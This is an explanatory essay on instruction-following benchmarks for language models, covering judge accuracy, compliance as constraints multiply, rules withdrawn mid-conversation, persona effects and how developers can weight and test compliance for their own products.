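IFEval predicts which models do better on WildIFEval's tasks. The two benchmarks' rankings have a Kendall correlation of 0.9, where 1 means that they agree on every pair of models and 0 means that they agree on half. But WildIFEval's ranking agrees even more closely with those from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge (0.96), and the science questions in GPQA (0.93). The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and almost any test will rank large models above small ones across such a range. The correlation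 therefore does little to help a developer choose between two models that both score 95%.

WildIFEval isn't a typical sample of user messages, because Lior and colleagues kept only the 10% of messages that their classifier was most certain contained constraints. An ordinary message probably has fewer constraints.

### Judges and their mistakes

Tests of constraints like these usually lack the certainty of a check done by a program. AdvancedIF, for example, covers conversations and system messages as well as single prompts, and its rubrics (lists of criteria) were written or checked by people. A language model typically decides whether a response meets each criterion, so the score depends on how well that model judges.

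In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this with 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Programs labelled the constraints that came with a checker, and people labelled the others. The researchers then compared 22 judges' verdicts with those labels. The F1 scores below combine how many of the relevant cases a judge finds with how often it is right when it reports one. The last column measures how well the judge ranks several responses to the same instruction.

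| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints broken | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

High scores in the first column are weak evidence that a judge is accurate, because the responses met 74.6% of the constraints. A judge that always answered "yes" would score about 0.85 in that column and zero in the next. DeepSeek-V3.2 does barely better than that. An earlier version of it graded WildIFEval, and if that version also overlooked many violations, the models did worse on WildIFEval than their scores suggest.

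People are also far from perfect on this test, which suggests that some constraints have no clear right answer. Constraints on style and situation were harder to judge than objective ones. Wen and colleagues also found that judges became less accurate as the responses improved, which is a problem when comparing the best models.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurately models judge whether a response meets a single criterion. It uses 3,486 such decisions, nearly two-thirds of them from AdvancedIF, divided into an easy set and a hard set. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on criteria met and criteria missed, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o, a common choice of judge, scored 84.4% on the easy set but 56.0% on the hard one. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the hard set, with 84.8%.

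GPT-4o does better than this in ordinary use, because the researchers chose cases on which judges disagreed. They had four models grade every criterion and discarded the criteria on which all four agreed. The hard cases are those on which the models still disagreed after a second round. In a separate check, unanimous verdicts matched human labels 96.6% of the time.

The score for o3, which ranked first, is also suspect because o3 helped determine the answers it was scored against. A hard case entered the benchmark only if o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed on the answer. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels in 85% of a sample of 160 cases.

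A judge can also be accurate on average and still give inconsistent verdicts. *MCJudgeBench* tested judges on 653 constraints and found that the more accurate ones weren't always the more consistent. Letting a judge reason first made it more accurate but didn't always make it more consistent. This is a serious problem for a study of rewording, because an inconsistent judge could make a stable model look sensitive to phrasing.

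Reporting the two kinds of grading separately is a sensible compromise. In *ComplexIF*, programs check format constraints in one set of tasks and a judge grades open-ended instructions in another, so the judge's errors can't affect the score for the first set.

### System messages and personas

Most products put a system message before the user's prompt. For the main IFEval++ results, Dong and colleagues used each developer's default system message or none, so those scores don't show how a model would perform with a product's own system message.

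*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) tested which constraints models fail to follow when they have to play a role. It attached one to three IFEval-style constraints to each task, in the same proportions as IFEval, and excluded contradictory combinations. The role mainly interfered with constraints that compete with writing in character, while the general ability to follow a format survived. For example, a model playing a chatty shopkeeper would probably manage a postscript more easily than a tight word limit. A developer whose product has a persona therefore can't estimate its compliance by subtracting a fixed number of points from a published score.

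### Many constraints at once

IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, a study from August 2026, used up to 12 per prompt. Each prompt combines a topic with constraints from 36 types, all of which a program can check. For example, one prompt requires an essay about renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The study tested 15 models on more than 4,500 prompts.

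With a single constraint, the models complied about 71% of the time on average. With eight, they met 40.7% of the individual constraints but satisfied all eight on only 5.7% of prompts. A simple curve fits the average share of constraints met when a prompt has $k$ of them:

$$72.0\%\times 0.922^{\,k-1}.$$

Each extra constraint reduces compliance with every constraint by about 8% of its previous level. The curve fitted to prompts with one to eight constraints predicted the results for prompts with nine to 12 to within 0.2 points on average.

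The averages hide large differences between models. These figures pool prompts of every length:

| Model | Constraints met | Prompts with all constraints met | Number of constraints at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |

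Gemini's result may be too low. The models had to put their answers between tags, and Gemini did so in only 47% of responses. When the tags were missing, the program graded everything the model had written, including any reasoning.

The limits in the last column don't carry over directly to ordinary requests, because many of these constraints are puzzles, such as writing a palindromic sentence, a hidden message or a sentence that includes its own correct length. A product that requires a title, a friendly tone and three bullet points is much less demanding.

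WildIFEval found no such decline. Tasks with more constraints were harder to complete in full, but models met about the same share of the individual constraints however many there were. Real users' constraints may interfere less with one another, as when someone asks for a poem with a puppy, black spots and dialogue. But WildIFEval didn't control for difficulty, so its longer lists may contain easier items, and its judge may have missed violations. The August study kept the difficulty of its constraints steady as the lists grew, so it is better evidence that the number of constraints alone can affect compliance, at least for demanding format rules.

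Giving three models five tries at each prompt raised success by at most 22 to 24 points, whereas the formula for independent attempts predicts a rise of more than 50. A model that fails a prompt once often keeps failing it. Telling models to plan first made no consistent difference.

### Rules that change during a conversation

IFEval gives each rule once, at the start, but people add, change and drop rules during a conversation. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, scripted conversations of four to eight turns in which a user does all three. In half of them, the user also asks an unrelated question before returning to the task. Programs check whether each response obeys the rules in force and whether it still follows any that the user has withdrawn. The second check, which Varshney and Yadav call relapse, covers only rules that the model would rarely satisfy by accident.

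In the first test, which used 240 conversations, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed 88.7% of the current rules on the first turn but only 65.3% by the eighth. It also kept following 10.9% of the withdrawn rules. It got every turn right in only 27.5% of conversations.

Asking the model to write down the current rules before each answer lowered success to 8.8%, and its lists were almost always wrong. On a different set of 300 conversations, the researchers had software keep the list instead. When the software repeated only the rules in force, success rose from 29.0% to 39.0%. When it also listed the withdrawn rules under a heading with an instruction not to follow them, relapse rose from 13.0% to 38.0%. This shows that mentioning a rule in order to cancel it can make the model more likely to follow it, although the second list also contained more text, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

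These are small models by the standards of 2026, and Varshney and Yadav note that stronger ones may rarely relapse. The result gives a developer using a large model a reason to test for the problem, but not an estimate of how often it will occur.

### Long instructions for agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, often using other software. Its instructions can run to several pages, and *AgentIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for such instructions. According to *SEIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow instructions, AgentIF contains 707 instructions from 50 real applications, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each. The constraints cover format, tool use and safety, and some apply only under certain conditions.

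An IFEval prompt is usually a sentence or two, so the benchmark does not test anything close to an agent's instructions. With 12 independent constraints, a model would have to meet each one about 94% of the time to meet all of them in half its attempts. When rules are conditional, the model also has to work out whether each one applies, which an IFEval score does not measure.

### Choosing a score for the wordings users choose

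A benchmark usually gives each of its wordings equal weight, but users choose some wordings more often than others. In an invented example, a company's help assistant has to keep its replies to 50 words when the user asks for that. The company tests three wordings of the limit on the same 100 requests, then looks at how often each wording would occur under two product designs. In the first, a menu inserts a standard sentence that users can edit, and in the second, users type the limit themselves.

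| Wording (invented figures) | Compliance | Share of use with the menu | Share of use without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use at most 50 words" | 98% | 95% | 50% |
| "Do not go over 50 words" | 90% | 4% | 30% |
| "Avoid any length above 50 words" | 60% | 1% | 20% |

If wording $j$ makes up a share $w_j$ of use and has compliance $c_j$, the company should expect overall compliance of

$$\sum_j w_j c_j.$$

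This comes to 97.3% with the menu and 88.0% without it. The same model fails more than four times as often when the menu is removed. The plain average of the three wordings is 82.7%, which doesn't match either design.

Worst-wording compliance, the rate for people who write the third sentence, is 60% in both cases. If those people are mostly one group of customers, such as speakers of a particular language, the company may care about this figure even when the weighted average is excellent. It should rerun the worst wording before acting, though, because the lowest of many measured rates is often low partly by chance.

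If the assistant obeyed all three wordings on 55 of the 100 requests, the all-pass score would be 55%, again under both designs. This is the right figure when one failure makes the whole set a failure, for example when a company promises that rephrasing a request will never change whether the reply fits, but it is a poor estimate of how often an individual user will be disappointed.

For real products, the weights, meaning how often users choose each wording, are usually unknown. WildIFEval's list of constraints doesn't show them because GPT-4o reworded each constraint. For example, 19% of the listed constraints that begin with a verb begin with "do". Many of those are presumably "do not", but the user may have written "without" or "no". The dataset includes the original messages, so researchers could count the wordings there. A company with its own records of user prompts can do the same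 to get weights for its product.

### Format rules, prohibitions and safety

None of these studies compares models' scores on format rules with how often they break safety rules, so they don't directly show whether a model with a high IFEval score will also respect a rule such as "never reveal a customer's address". The indirect evidence is mixed even for harmless prohibitions.

The August 2026 study includes several bans. The first column of figures shows compliance when the constraint was the only one in the prompt, and the second shows average compliance over prompts with one to 12 constraints.

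| Constraint | Alone | All prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Avoid a given letter | 47% | 51% |
| Write a set number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Write a set number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

Models could avoid one word or all digits fairly reliably even when they had many other rules to follow. But avoiding a letter was hard even before other rules were added, so following prohibitions isn't a single skill. Models met counting constraints easily in isolation but less well as rules were added, so a model's score on one counting constraint alone is weak evidence of how well it follows either kind of ban.

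The same study tested models on 444 prompts with contradictory constraints to see which they would break. Models nearly always followed a ban on digits over a demand for numbers with a certain sum, but they always broke a ban on the letter "e" when the prompt also demanded a word such as "telephone". Whether a model prioritizes a prohibition seems to depend on the particular rules, so a developer with two rules that might conflict needs to test that pair.

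*StateWise* gives more direct evidence that gains from single-turn training may not transfer fully to conversations. Training Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary single-turn constraints raised the share of current rules it obeyed from 79.9% to 84.7%, but relapse also rose from 13.0% to 16.4%, an increase small enough to be partly noise. With the researchers' fuller training on conversations, relapse rose clearly, to 24.6%. They reversed this increase by training the model to prefer responses that did not follow withdrawn rules. The final model handled whole conversations better than the original, even though its IFEval score fell from 72.5% to 66.0%.

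Safety rules also differ from these constraints in that users of a real product may try to make the model break them, which nobody does in IFEval. Lior and colleagues noticed that some of the WildIFEval tasks with the most constraints were attempts to trick a model into producing toxic or controversial text. A model that obeyed all of those constraints would get a perfect score for following instructions but fail at safety. Better instruction following could therefore make a model safer or less safe, depending on whose instructions it puts first.

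Researchers could start looking for direct evidence in AgentIF, whose constraints include both formatting and safety requirements. They could check whether the models that best follow the formatting requirements also best follow the safety requirements. They would need to compare models of similar overall ability. Otherwise they would find the same broad agreement seen between scores on WildIFEval and a test of academic knowledge.

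### What the simple tests are good for

IFEval-style tests are still well suited to comparing two versions of one product, for example before and after a change to its system message, because they cost little to run and are repeatable. The model, the prompts and the grading rules stay fixed, so many of the doubts about real use matter less.

Failures are also more informative than passes. A model could be bad at capital letters and good at everything a particular product needs, so Dong and colleagues go a little too far when they argue that a model must handle simple constraints reliably before it can handle conversations and other complex settings. But when a model breaks a plain word limit that the product relies on, the developer knows there is a problem without depending on a judge's opinion. She only has to confirm that the checker was right, and the JSON responses with code markers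 around them show why that is worth doing.

### What to measure before relying on a score

A developer should begin with the prompts her product will receive. She can sample them and record which constraints occur, how many appear together and how people word them. If the product hasn't launched, a small trial will give better estimates than a benchmark's equal weights.

She should then test the complete product, including its system message, tool descriptions and a realistic conversation history. Running each prompt several times will show how much the results vary without any rewording. She can then change only the wording of a constraint and compare compliance rates. If users can withdraw a rule, some test conversations should include that. If software reminds the model of its rules, the *StateWise* results suggest listing only those still in force.

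Programs should grade whatever they can. For the rest, people should grade a sample of both the responses the judge passed and those it failed, because the judge's main weakness is probably that it misses violations. Reading the passing responses will also catch empty answers that satisfy every check.

The choice of score depends on what a failure costs. For a word limit on a summary, average compliance weighted by use is probably enough. For a rule whose violation could harm someone, the developer needs to test that rule itself, with people trying to get around it, and she needs many tests. If a model passes all $n$ independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about

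$$\frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. Twenty clean passes are compatible with a failure rate of about 14%, and 300 with a rate of 1%. At 100,000 requests a day, 1% is a thousand failures, and the estimate holds only if the tests resemble what users will send.
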